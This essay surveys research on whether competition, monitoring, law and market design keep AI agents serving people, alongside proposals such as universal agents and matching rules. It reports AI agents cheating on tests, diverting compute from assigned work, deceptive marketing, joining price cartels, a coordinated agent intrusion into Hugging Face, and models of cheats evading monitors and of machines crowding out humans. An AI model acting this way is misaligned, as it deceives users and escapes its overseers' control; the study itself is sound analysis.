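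That comparison is less comforting than it looks, because hunter-gatherers once occupied far more of the world and lost most of it to farmers and settlers who wanted the land. Barnett considers a version of this objection, that people might be like the wild animals that die when a forest becomes a field. He replies that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements, and might also enhance their own abilities.

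Mohseni accepts part of this. If an AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, people keep their baseline even if bargaining fails and no one cares about them. So the disagreement is mostly about whether AIs will want the same land, energy and materials that people need. AIs with insatiable goals will, and they wouldn't need force to get them because they could outbid people.

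Barnett also argues that even if AIs extorted wealth from people, people would be no worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would make the whole economy so much larger. In the war example, whether this holds depends on both how much the total grows and how much the AI's chance of winning rises. Suppose the AI's work doubles the total from 100 to 200, with the same odds and costs as before. People then end up with between 15 and 25, still far below their original 100. If the total grows to 1,050, they get at least 100 even on the worst terms they would accept. But if the AI's chance of winning also rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the total has to reach 10,500 to guarantee them that much.

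The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to Barnett's post, doubts that the law would hold. He argues that few people look hard for ways to profit from crime and that most want to do what those around them respect, which is why a society can usually trust its police, judges and tax inspectors. If nearly everyone looked for such opportunities and took the profitable ones, nobody reliable would be left to enforce the rules. Byrnes adds that selfish and capable AIs could all gain by agreeing to take what people own. Barnett answers that people learned to respect property because the rules worked, and that AIs facing similar coordination problems would probably learn to do the same.

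Even if AIs kept rules about one another's property, those rules might not protect people. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nobody considers a farmer a thief for collecting his hens' eggs. AIs could likewise still trust an AI that took people's property, much as European states kept rules about one another's property while they took land overseas. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds, so they wouldn't have to judge an AI's honesty by how it treats people. Nobody can do this reliably yet, and Salib and Goldstein note that we have no way to check what goals an AI system really has.

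Barnett's best answer is that AIs will themselves become obsolete. People tend to protect the old partly because they expect to be old, and an AI might protect weaker parties because newer AIs will soon be stronger than it is. A rule that let the strong rob the weak would threaten most of the AIs that had to agree to it. But a rule that protected all AIs and no humans would give them the same security and still let them take from humans. Barnett's argument works only if AIs would find it hard to separate AIs from humans in such a rule, or hard to trust a rule that did.

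Mohseni adds that somebody has to enforce the law once people can't. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on that AI's care for them. If the restraint is built into each AI, it is a form of alignment. Either way, people still need some AIs to have some concern for them, though the law might reduce how many.

AIs' property is hardest to separate from people's property while AI agents hold most of their assets on behalf of people. An agent that manages a person's savings fails at its task if another AI seizes them, so it has a reason to defend property laws that protect people, but only while it keeps working for that person.

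## Whether competition keeps agents working for people

An agent that manages a person's savings can neglect the job without breaking any law, for example by using its computing power for something the person never asked for. Competition might discourage this, since a wasteful agent costs its owner money. But competition can also make agents that give little away more common, because they have more left to grow with.

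### When useful work pays better

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies firms whose AI agents divide their computing power between useful work and a task that the owner doesn't value. For instance, a coding agent might work on passing performance tests without delivering the software its firm needs. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own test score. The owner knows this but can't dictate how the agent uses the computing power.

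If the agents at every firm divert more computing from useful work, each worker gets less AI help and produces less. Firms then want fewer workers, and wages fall until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful computing more profitable, which gives the agents more reason to return to useful work because they care about profit.

In Pinter's illustration, if every agent halves its useful computing, wages fall by 13% and one more unit of useful computing becomes 74% more profitable. Even at the old wage, it would have become 59% more profitable, because each firm would have so little of it. Falling wages therefore account for a fairly small part of the restraint, and that part comes at workers' expense. An agent that cared only about its test score would ignore the restraint entirely.

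Diversion can also hurt other firms, as when an agent breaks into systems outside its own. Pinter assumes that it raises the risk of a loss to the whole economy. If agents divert a share X of all computing, the chance of this loss is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where ξ measures how fast the risk grows. People keep only a fraction ρ of output when the loss occurs, so on average a share m = 1 − (1 − ρ)q of profit survives. An agent diverts computing until

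m × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = score from one more unit of diversion.

A higher risk lowers the left side but not the right, because the agent gets its score whether or not the loss happens. So an agent that expects the others to divert a lot has reason to do the same.

In Pinter's example, the loss destroys 99% of output. The economy then has three equilibria, meaning levels of diversion that agents would choose if they expected them. The table scales output so that it would be 1 if agents diverted nothing.

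| Computing diverted | Chance of the common loss | Output before any loss | Output people can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 35% | 83% | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 87% | 99% | 0.66 | 0.015 |

Only the top and bottom rows are stable, meaning that small errors in what agents expect shrink over time. Both rows have the same agents and technology, so what agents expect of one another could determine whether people end up with most of what the economy can produce or almost none of it. If the loss reduced the agents' scores as much as it reduced profits, the risk would no longer encourage diversion.

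Pinter asked AI models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families to estimate realistic values, and collected twelve responses. The central estimates in each response led to a single equilibrium. Across the twelve, agents diverted between 1% and 7% of computing, and the chance of the common loss was between 0.1% and 1.3%.

This is weak evidence about real agents. The models were judging systems much like themselves, and Pinter acknowledges that the low diversion was largely an input, since the models had estimated how much agents would divert without any common risk. The calculation adds only that the risk raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. Less favourable assumptions can make the common loss likely. Two of the 36 scenarios that the models also supplied implied a chance of about 68% and 83%. The exercise is useful mainly as a list of what researchers would have to measure.

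Pinter's agents also act separately. If one AI system directed the computing at many firms, it would take into account that diversion lowers those firms' wage bills and raises the risk they share. Pinter finds that such a system could divert either more or less than separate agents would.

### Machines that copy themselves

Pinter keeps the agents' aims fixed, but Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, let those aims change through copying errors. In their economy, software determines how a machine's output is divided between people and new machines, and each new machine runs a copy of the software of the machine that made it. Machines are used up in production, so each has to make exactly one replacement to keep the stock steady. In an efficient economy, the rest of its output goes to people. If a copying error leads a machine to make 1.1 replacements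 instead, machines with that error will multiply unless something stops them.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices stop a mutant that makes extra copies of itself from spreading. Nobody pays for the extra copies, so the firm that owns the mutant loses money by running it at full power. The firm therefore gives it less electricity, and it makes fewer copies.

If buyers see only an imprecise record of how many copies a machine made, they can still spot one that makes far too many, but one that makes slightly too many looks almost normal. Ely and Szentes prove that as the mutation gets smaller, the market's penalty shrinks much faster than the mutant's advantage. As a rough illustration, suppose a mutant makes d extra copies per generation and the market's response prevents 10d² copies per generation. A mutant with 0.5 extra copies would lose 2.5 and die out, but one with 0.01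 would lose only 0.001 and could grow from one machine in a thousand to half the stock in fewer than 800 generations.

This is why human consumption falls to zero in every stable equilibrium, however precise the record is. This happens even though people own all the firms and electricity and decide how much electricity each machine gets.

The result holds only if nobody can correct the software. Real developers can retrain or withdraw a model, and they would have many chances over 800 generations. But they would have to notice an error too small to show up in market prices. The proof also doesn't establish how long the takeover would take in practice.

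### Agents that refuse to trade with cheats

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) leaves out human control and asks whether agents could keep one another working for people. In its farming game, half the farms grow barley and half grow hops. A barley farm and a hops farm have to trade before either can brew beer. Each farm then gives some of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms close every round, and new ones go to the existing farms in proportion to what they invested. A new farm inherits the rules of the farm that won it.

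Altruistic farms give people half their beer and trade with anyone. A selfish farm trades just as often but invests all its beer, so it wins twice as many new farms. If every farm closed each round, selfish farms would grow from one among 99 altruists to a majority in seven rounds.

Farms can slow this down by refusing to trade with any farm that doesn't give to people. But a farm that keeps giving loses nothing if it stops refusing. Once enough farms have stopped, selfish farms can find partners again. Strict enforcers prevent this by also refusing farms that don't enforce the rule, so a lone farm that deviates in any way has nobody to trade with.

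Strict enforcers are safe only while they are common. Suppose a share u of farms is selfish. A selfish farm finds a willing partner with probability u and keeps all its beer. An enforcer finds one with probability 1 − u and keeps half. Selfish farms therefore grow faster once

u > (1 − u)/2,

which happens when they exceed a third of the population. To recover from there, enforcers would need to regain more than two thirds. Random changes in the rules will occasionally push the population across this line, and it is much easier to cross in the selfish direction. Chassang proves that with ten farms and very rare changes, enforcers who give away half their beer would make up the whole population only about 0.2% of the time in the long run. With more farms, the figure is even lower.

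As a remedy, Chassang proposes pragmatic enforcers, farms that give to people and refuse outsiders only when their own kind forms a large majority. For farms that give away half, that majority must be at least two thirds. Below that level they give nothing, so selfish farms never grow faster than pragmatic enforcers. In the long run, a population that mixes the two types consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. The drawback of this resilience is that people get nothing from pragmatic enforcers whenever the majority is lost.

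Chassang also simulated the game with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna making the decisions for 100 farms. Each farm had a short written list of rules, which its trading partner could read. After every round the model revised the list to reflect what had worked, and it sometimes rewrote one rule from scratch. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 rounds for each starting list.

| Rules at the start | Share of beer given to people | Beer given to people | Total beer | Offers of trade that succeeded |
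|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Strict enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Strict enforcers gave people a larger share than ordinary enforcers, but hardly any more beer, because they turned down so many trades. Pragmatic enforcers gave people about a quarter more beer than either, though with ten runs each the difference is barely statistically convincing.

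Generosity declined under every set of rules. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with any of the first three lists gave people about 6% on average. The pragmatic farms also gave less over time, but always more than the others. Few farms became openly selfish. More often, the rule about people became weaker or conditional, or was replaced by notes about which seeds grew best.

The simulation isn't a clean test of the theory, because its pragmatic farms were kinder than the theoretical ones. They aimed to give people 30% even when a partner had made no commitment, and they relaxed their trading rules when average giving fell below 40%. The simulation also deliberately sped up evolution by replacing 40 of the 100 farms every round.

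This works only if agents can read the rules their partners actually follow, and only if they need partners. A farm that could grow both crops would lose nothing when others refused to deal with it. Chassang accepts that this kind of enforcement fails once production is heavily concentrated. Such enforcement therefore depends on rough equality among the agents, even though it is meant to protect people who cannot compete with any of them.

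### How often monitors must catch a cheat

Monitors, developers or customers can also impose the penalty. Mohseni derives a simple condition for when that is enough, as part of the model in which people's safety depends on leverage or care. Suppose each type of agent grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. Aligned agents leave a share x of theirs to people, and cheats leave nothing. Monitors catch a cheat with probability q and take away a fraction σ of what it has. Cheats spread if

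σ × q < x.

Suppose aligned agents leave people 10% and keep 90%, while cheats keep everything unless they are caught, in which case they lose 30%. If monitors catch cheats half the time, cheats keep 85% on average and die out. If monitors catch them only a fifth of the time, they keep 94% on average. They then grow about 4% faster than aligned agents in each round, and could go from 1% of the population to half in a little over 100 rounds.

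Under this condition, aligned agents become harder to protect as they leave more to people. If they left people 20%, for example, monitors would have to catch cheats more than two thirds of the time for a 30% penalty to work.

Monitoring is also less reliable if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, since a cheat won't report other cheats. In the example with a detection rate of one half, cheats still die out if they start as less than a third of the population, but take over if they start as more.

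People also cannot rely on a few generous AIs. Mohseni shows that when several AIs care about people, a gift from one also satisfies the others, so each has a reason to leave the giving to the rest. The AIs that give the least also grow the fastest.

### Rewarding the agents that help

People can also help aligned agents grow faster by giving them extra rewards. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find that this works only if people can direct the rewards fairly accurately. An AI that makes people healthier or richer may increase what they can spend on AI, but its rivals benefit from that spending too, so it gains no advantage over an AI that did nothing.

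Suppose an agent that helps people gives up 10% of the resources it would otherwise use to multiply. People give a bonus to agents they believe to be aligned, but misjudge one in five, so aligned agents get the bonus 80% of the time and selfish ones 20% of the time. The difference is 60 percentage points, so for selection to favour agents that always help, the bonus must be at least 10/0.6, or about 17%, of an agent's normal resources. If people judged no better than chance, no bonus would be large enough.

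Alignment can survive to some extent even without a bonus, as a kind of insurance. Copies of one model share weights and infrastructure, so they can all fail at once, and they may need people to get them running again. If people prefer to restore copies that have helped them, a family of models does best when some of its copies help and the rest concentrate on multiplying. Lo and Zhao calculate the share that selection favours as

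p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative. Here p is the chance of a common failure in each generation, c the cost of helping, and s the accuracy of people's judgement. The last term contains the AI's own capacity to recover, a, divided by people's capacity to restore it, h.

With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost, the share is 20% at best, when people never misjudge and the AI cannot recover alone. It falls to zero if people's accuracy drops below about 86%. Even with perfect accuracy, it falls to zero once the AI's own ability to recover reaches about a fifth of people's.

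Both supports may weaken over time. AI families have reason to invest in recovering without people's help, and if they multiply, people's limited help is spread over more copies. Judging agents also takes effort, and because the resulting alignment benefits even people who made no effort, each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Customers are similarly tempted not to pay extra for an honest agent when most of the benefit goes to strangers.

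When people judge imperfectly, a severe penalty can let an AI gain more by looking aligned or evading control than by being aligned. Lo and Zhao show that even where selection favours some helpful behaviour, there may be too little of it to keep the human population from declining.

### What training to win customers does

These models assume that honesty or generosity puts an agent at a disadvantage in competition. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a version of this assumption by training language models to win over simulated audiences. They explicitly instructed the language models to stay truthful.

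| Setting | Gain from training | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

An audience that can't check a claim rewards it whether or not it is true, so training a model on the audience's reactions can teach it to exaggerate without anyone intending it. The percentages measure increases in dishonesty, not how common it became, and a rise of 188.6% may start from a low level. A simulated audience also can't complain after a bad purchase, as real customers sometimes do, though often too late to affect the sale.

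The pressure to win customers affects models differently. Tang and colleagues tested models as sellers of software tools, without any new training, and only Gemini 3.8 Flash exaggerated enough to ruin buyers' choices.

Other tests suggest that models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a security startup, published results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for 25 scenarios in which an AI agent could cheat on a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also the most misleading seller, and the two results may be related.

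All five models cheated at least sometimes in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked about it afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The institute counted any action outside the permitted scope as cheating, and it had not prompted any model to cheat. It treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

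These are test results, not market data. They show that models vary widely in how much they cheat, so competition could select for or against cheating, but they don't show which it does. To learn that, researchers would need to know whether customers notice when a model cheats, and whether they then leave it. A customer who asks for working software and gets a program that only passes the tests may take months to discover the difference.

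### Whether good values can compete

Suppose developers solved these problems and could give an agent exactly the values they wanted. In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether agents with good values could then compete with agents that lack them.

Carlsmith separates this question from the problem of wasteful rivalry. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less, so an agreement could help both. The harder case is an opponent whose values themselves give it an advantage. Values often give no such advantage. An agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and one that wants people to flourish both need resources first, and the second can copy everything the first does until it is time to use them.

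Copying stops working against what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Even the paperclip maker would consider that a waste and gladly agree to a slower pace, but locusts would refuse because they want the consumption itself.

Carlsmith also lists more ordinary handicaps for good agents: they may refuse to lie, may stop to reflect, and have fragile human bodies to protect. Refusing to lie would have been a handicap in El and Zou's simulated sales. Carlsmith is unsure how bad a future of unrestrained competition would be, since intelligence, and perhaps consciousness, might survive in it. Still, he thinks the best futures probably require limits on competition, but that the power to impose them would itself be dangerous.

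In a more hopeful talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that human values are themselves a product of fierce competition. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight one another, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and anger at people who cheat. Other animals show many of the same drives, which suggests that these did not arise in humans by chance. Many competing AIs might therefore arrive at similar values. Competition also doesn't always leave one winner. When a species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and many kinds of plankton coexist in the sea.

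Millidge's argument depends on several conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, so that others can unite against one that cheats. They need gains from cooperation, the ability to communicate, and memories of how others behaved. Their reasoning must also be limited enough that they rely on general rules, such as not stealing, instead of calculating each time whether a theft would benefit them. AI agents may not meet several of these conditions. Some may be much stronger than others, although Millidge notes that an agent can be stronger than any single rival and still weaker than all of them together. They may also be clever enough to work out the best moment to cheat.

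A population of AIs could satisfy all of these conditions and still neglect people. Millidge argues that cooperation spreads because it benefits those who practise it. Chassang points out that generosity within a group of humans can make the group stronger, whereas what AIs give to people makes the AIs as a group grow more slowly. Competition could thus produce agents that are honest and even kind to one another but not to people. Millidge's argument applies to people mainly while they are still useful partners or can join a coalition that matters.

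Carlsmith's locusts, agents whose only goal is to consume, are an extreme case that nobody has a commercial reason to build. The more immediate danger is that agents gradually lose commitments that put them at a competitive disadvantage, as in Chassang's simulation, where notes about seeds displaced the rule about people.

### Breeders, customers and spreading ideas

Evolution does not require DNA, and a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, described in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), argues that we are entering an era of "evolvable AI". But an AI company's choices are not much like natural selection in the wild. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich point out that an evolutionary process can be more or less Darwinian, and they are not convinced by the argument, as it stands, that natural selection will give AIs selfish drives. Mohseni also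 compares selection by developers to domestication, and counts retiring a misbehaving model as one of the penalties that can stop cheats from spreading.

Dogs are a better comparison than wolves, then, as long as people do the breeding. Boudry makes a similar point in the title *Why AI is not about to go feral* (Quillette, 2026), since a feral animal is a domesticated one that has escaped human care. Developers can remove a trait far faster than dog breeders can. For example, Claude Opus 5's habit of joining price cartels was gone in its successor.

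Breeders get the traits they select for, though, and sometimes others they didn't want. People who bred dogs for flat faces, for example, also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Developers select agents partly by test scores and sales, and customers select them by what they notice before and shortly after buying. This favours agents that do good work where quality is easy to see, but elsewhere it favours those that appear to. Pinter suggests that firms' ability to switch to a less wasteful AI provider could add to the discipline of prices, but firms would first have to notice the waste, and competition between advisers has the same weakness.

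Buyers also choose agents that work for them, which may be bad for everyone else. A pricing agent that keeps prices high serves the shop that chose it, so selection has worked as intended, but the shop's customers pay more.

Ideas and mistakes can spread among agents without any developer or customer choosing them. In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, about 700 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They exchanged passwords and attack methods on a shared message board they had set up. Chassang finds no sign in the reports that the agents copied themselves, but sees ideas spreading among them much as genes spread in a population. Some agents resisted, including one that said the intrusion was clearly unethical and that it would not join. Others went along because their peers were already doing it. The agent that had started the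 board misunderstood how its task was scored, and later agents inherited the mistake along with its notes.

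## Ways of keeping the conditions in place

Buyers and developers don't reliably select agents that serve people, so researchers and governments have looked for ways to change the market. Most proposals aim at rough equality, either by giving people better agents or by reducing the advantage of having a better one. Fewer try to add concern for people where it is missing. Some of the proposals interfere with each other.

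### A guaranteed agent for everyone

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes three gaps: some people have no agent, some have a worse one than others, and some can run only one while a large firm runs thousands. It discusses narrowing these gaps through "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to a certain level of AI help, much as a universal basic income would entitle them to money. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. The paper leaves open which would work better and how good the agent would have to be.

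The bargaining experiments partly show how good a guaranteed agent would need to be. An agent's share of a deal depends partly on how it compares with the other side's agent. GPT-5-mini got a smaller share against a stronger model than against its equal, so a guaranteed agent would get less whenever businesses upgraded theirs. Avoiding plain errors depends more on the agent's own ability. In the tests by Liang and Xu, nearly all the loss-making contracts came from the weakest models. A modest public agent could therefore spare people the worst deals even if it got them a smaller share of the good ones. It would still need regular upgrades, because strong opponents can draw a weaker agent into mistakes.

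Even identical agents would not produce equal results because, as Sharp and colleagues point out, people differ in how well they use the same agent. Some parties would also still have more agents than others. A landlord's agents can try thousands of asking prices and learn from the replies, while each tenant's agent negotiates one lease. A public agent would also have a conflict of interest whenever its user disputed a tax bill.

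### Who pays for a free agent

In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal agent for adults that shops, fills in forms and negotiates. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that everyone will have "an exceptionally capable personal agent" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada started using Muse within weeks.

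Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes the agent as free for most of what people need. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* also reports plans at $20 and $100 a month, and Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that the most advanced models and heavy use will require a subscription. OpenAI's competing agent, Dots, was still limited to high-paying users in October, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*. So Muse gives an agent to many people who had none, but it doesn't close the gaps in the quality and number of agents people have.

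Those gaps favour people who make large deals. In *Project Deal*, the stronger model got its users about $2.50 more per item, on goods worth about $20. At that rate, somebody paying 1,200 dollars a year for a better agent would need 480 deals to recover the cost. Somebody selling a house for 500,000 dollars would recover it from a price a quarter of one percent higher. (Meta's announcement has no figures on how well Muse bargains on any plan.)

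Businesses will pay for much of the free service. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports that Meta plans to charge them fees on purchases made through the agent. Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more per American user than the several hundred dollars a year that Meta's apps earn. Suppose the fee is 3% and competition has pushed a product's price down to its cost of 100. Sellers must then charge about 103.10 to have 100 left after the fee. Shoppers therefore pay the fee, and if shops charge everyone the same price, people who don't use Muse pay it too.

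Fees also give the agent's owner a reason to influence what people buy. With a percentage fee, Meta earns more from an expensive product than from a cheap one, and nothing when the best advice is to keep the old machine. If only some sellers pay, Meta gains by sending buyers to them. Muse may never steer anyone this way, but the safeguards Meta describes address other dangers. A second program, Sentinel, has to approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Muse asks its user before a purchase and keeps conversations from Meta's advertising systems, although shopping could "indirectly" affect the ads people see, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. The approval request lets a user stop a bad purchase but doesn't show any better offer the agent left out.

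### When equal agents cost too much

The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* warns of a costly arms race between shoppers and businesses. Suppose a buyer and a seller would normally split a surplus of 60 equally, but either can use a stronger agent that costs 4 per deal and moves 6 from the other side to its user.

| Who has the stronger agent | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
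|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Only the seller | 24 | 32 | 56 |
| Both | 26 | 26 | 52 |

Each side gains by upgrading, whatever the other does, so both pay for upgrades whose advantages cancel out. Equalising the agents leaves the buyer 2 better off than in the middle row and the seller 6 worse off. The objection that equality can cost more than inequality is therefore correct for these numbers.

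It becomes much weaker if agents become cheap. Meta aims to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If the stronger agent cost 0.40 instead of 4, each side would keep 29.60 when both had one. But both sides might spend the savings on more computing per deal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to cost more when the stakes are higher if extra computing improves results, though they also expect the improvement to level off at some point.

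Sharp and colleagues list further drawbacks. Limiting how powerful agents may be could hold back useful research, and requiring computing power to be shared could take it from projects that would benefit more people. Heavy regulation might lead developers to leave small countries, whose people would then have no agent at all. If a government gave everyone the same company's agent, that company would become hard to replace. These are stronger arguments against restricting the best agents than against helping people who have none.

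A market could instead pair agents of similar strength, as chess sites pair players. GPT-4.1 accepted losses five times as often when it faced o3 as it did on average, and pairing would prevent many such mistakes. But pairing works only where trading partners are interchangeable. A tenant who wants a particular flat can't exchange the landlord's agent for a weaker one. An agent could also bargain badly on purpose in small deals to lower its rating before an important one. A platform could avoid both problems by giving both sides copies of the same agent, but then both would depend on the platform's honesty.

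### Consumers and platforms

Consumers have always been at a disadvantage to the companies they deal with, so even an imperfect agent may reduce inequality. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that the wealthy get from lawyers, brokers and assistants. An agent can challenge an unfair charge that its user has no time to dispute, and many users' agents could organise a joint complaint. Shahidi and colleagues add that most people buy a home only about once a decade, from professionals who sell homes daily, but an agent can draw on millions of past transactions. Companies that profit when customers choose the wrong phone contract would lose some of that income.

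How much people gain depends partly on whether platforms let users bring their own agents. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish these from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A user's own agent can compare several platforms. The platform's agent has better data and tools, but the platform may use it to steer customers and has little reason to let it mention a cheaper offer elsewhere.

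American law puts platforms in a strong position to keep agents out. As Pattison and colleagues explain, a platform can ban automated access in its terms of service and sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when somebody gets round its technical barriers. In 2000 a court stopped a service that compared online auctions, because its software generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In Amazon's current case against Perplexity, a preliminary injunction points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from the platform as well as from its user.

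Pattison and colleagues propose the opposite starting point, that people may send an agent wherever they may go themselves. The agent would have to identify itself and its purpose. Platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents and could restrict them only as far as necessary to prevent a specific harm. This would restore rough equality, because a customer whose agent can easily move their business elsewhere can credibly refuse bad terms. Websites have a legitimate complaint about the cost of serving so many automated visitors, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets sites charge these visitors for each page they collect. A fee that covers the cost seems fair, but a dominant platform could set its fee high enough to keep rival agents out.

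### Rules under which skill matters less

A market can make agents' skill matter less instead of making agents equally capable. With a posted price, a person with a weak agent pays the same as one with a strong agent. Suppose a product costs the seller 20, and one buyer in four would pay up to 80 while the rest would pay up to 40. If the seller must post a single price, it makes an average profit of 20 per potential buyer at a price of 40 and only 15 at a price of 80. So it charges 40, and the buyers who would have paid 80 each gain 40. If the seller could instead charge each buyer the most they would pay, no buyer would gain anything.

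But rival sellers can also see the prices that buyers see, and hiding rivals' prices roughly halved the price increase in the experiments by Bichler and colleagues. Restricting when sellers may change their prices avoids part of this problem. In 2011 Austria allowed petrol stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but to lower them at any time. If all sellers set prices at the same moment, a faster one can't respond to the others, and in the earlier example of two shops both prices fall to 10. A rule that fixed prices for a day would also give a seller who undercut a cartel a day of extra sales before the others could retaliate. But prices would react more slowly to real shortages.

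A similar rule could end the races between share traders. Stock exchanges usually process orders one at a time, so even a tiny lead matters. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them all at one price. A trader with a lead of 10 millionths of a second would benefit only when news arrived in the last ten-thousandth of the interval. The rest of the time, traders would have to compete on price. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimated that ending the races would lower the market's cost of trading by about 17%.

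Other rules make honesty the best strategy. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, a buyer who values an item at 80 can bid 80. If the next bid is 70, the buyer pays 70. Bidding 75 would not have lowered that price, and it would have lost the buyer the item if a rival had bid 77. A weak agent that knows the most its principal would pay therefore does as well as the most capable one.

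### Honest agents in matching markets

Some markets, such as the one for school places, have no price to bargain over. In the system Boston once used, each school first admitted applicants who had listed it as their top choice, and these admissions were final. Suppose Ben prefers school X, then Y, then Z. X will admit someone else, but Y, which has only one place, would rank Ben above all other applicants. If Ben's agent honestly lists X first, Y gives its place to someone who listed Y first, and Ben ends up at Z. A cleverer agent would get Ben into Y by listing it first.

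Under a procedure called deferred acceptance, schools hold places only provisionally. When X rejects Ben, he applies to Y, which drops a lower-ranked applicant to admit him. He loses nothing by listing X first, so both agents get him into Y. Market designers have known this procedure since 1962, but people find it tedious to rank hundreds of options. Shahidi and colleagues think AI agents could make it practical on a large scale by ranking the options based on a person's description of what they want.

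*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared five matching procedures with free negotiation in three settings, which were jobs, high schools and nurseries. Each market had five agents applying and five choosing among the applicants. In the negotiated markets, the agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds. In the others, the applicants submitted rankings and an algorithm used them to make the matches. The researchers ran 100 trials of every combination.

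A match is stable if no applicant and school (or employer) would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match at least 86% of the time in every combination. Negotiation between randomly paired agents did so at most 60% of the time. When applicants could choose whom to approach, the rate for negotiation usually stayed below 70%, although it reached 99 to 100% in a few combinations.

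The best procedure for efficiency was to draw the applicants' order by lot and let each in turn take their favourite of what remained. This resembles the jungle economy, except that luck rather than strength decides who goes first. The result was efficient for the applicants at least 99% of the time, compared with at most 46% for negotiation between random pairs.

Under deferred acceptance, the agents also reported their true preferences more often than people did, 95% of the time compared with about 55% in a similar experiment. Under the Boston rule they often misreported, and those that did tended to get a better match at others' expense. In their reasoning, the agents sometimes mentioned the procedure's name and its best strategy, although the instructions contained neither, so the models had probably learned about it from published texts.

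All agents in a given market ran on the same model, either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the experiment didn't test whether these rules protect weak agents from strong ones. In theory they do if the weak agent recognises that honesty is its best strategy, but it may not. Under a more complicated procedure in which honesty is also the best strategy, Gemini agents were usually honest only 70 to 90% of the time.

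Even perfect rules leave several advantages in place. A better agent may understand its principal's wishes better, judge more accurately which school is good, or write an application that moves its principal up the school's list. In an auction, the richest bidder still gets the scarce item, even if everyone is honest. Somebody also has to choose the rules, and a platform that profits from haggling or from selling prominent placement has little reason to adopt such rules.

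### Loyalty, disclosure and identity

Lawyers and many other human advisers owe their clients a duty of loyalty. Sharp and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty for public agents, which would require them to act only in the user's interest. For a private agent, the duty would have to fall on the company that provides it, because an AI system is not a legal person. This would restore shared concern in a narrow form, since only the agent's provider would have to care about the user.

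An auditor could test loyalty by giving an agent the same shopping task twice and swapping which product pays a commission. A loyal agent's choice wouldn't change. A strict duty of loyalty would probably ban such commissions, which would remove much of the money that pays for free agents. Britain banned commissions for investment advisers at the end of 2012, and some advisers then stopped serving customers with small savings. Giving everyone a loyal agent may therefore require public money. Loyalty also doesn't protect the other side of a deal, since a shop's pricing agent can keep prices high while being loyal to the shop.

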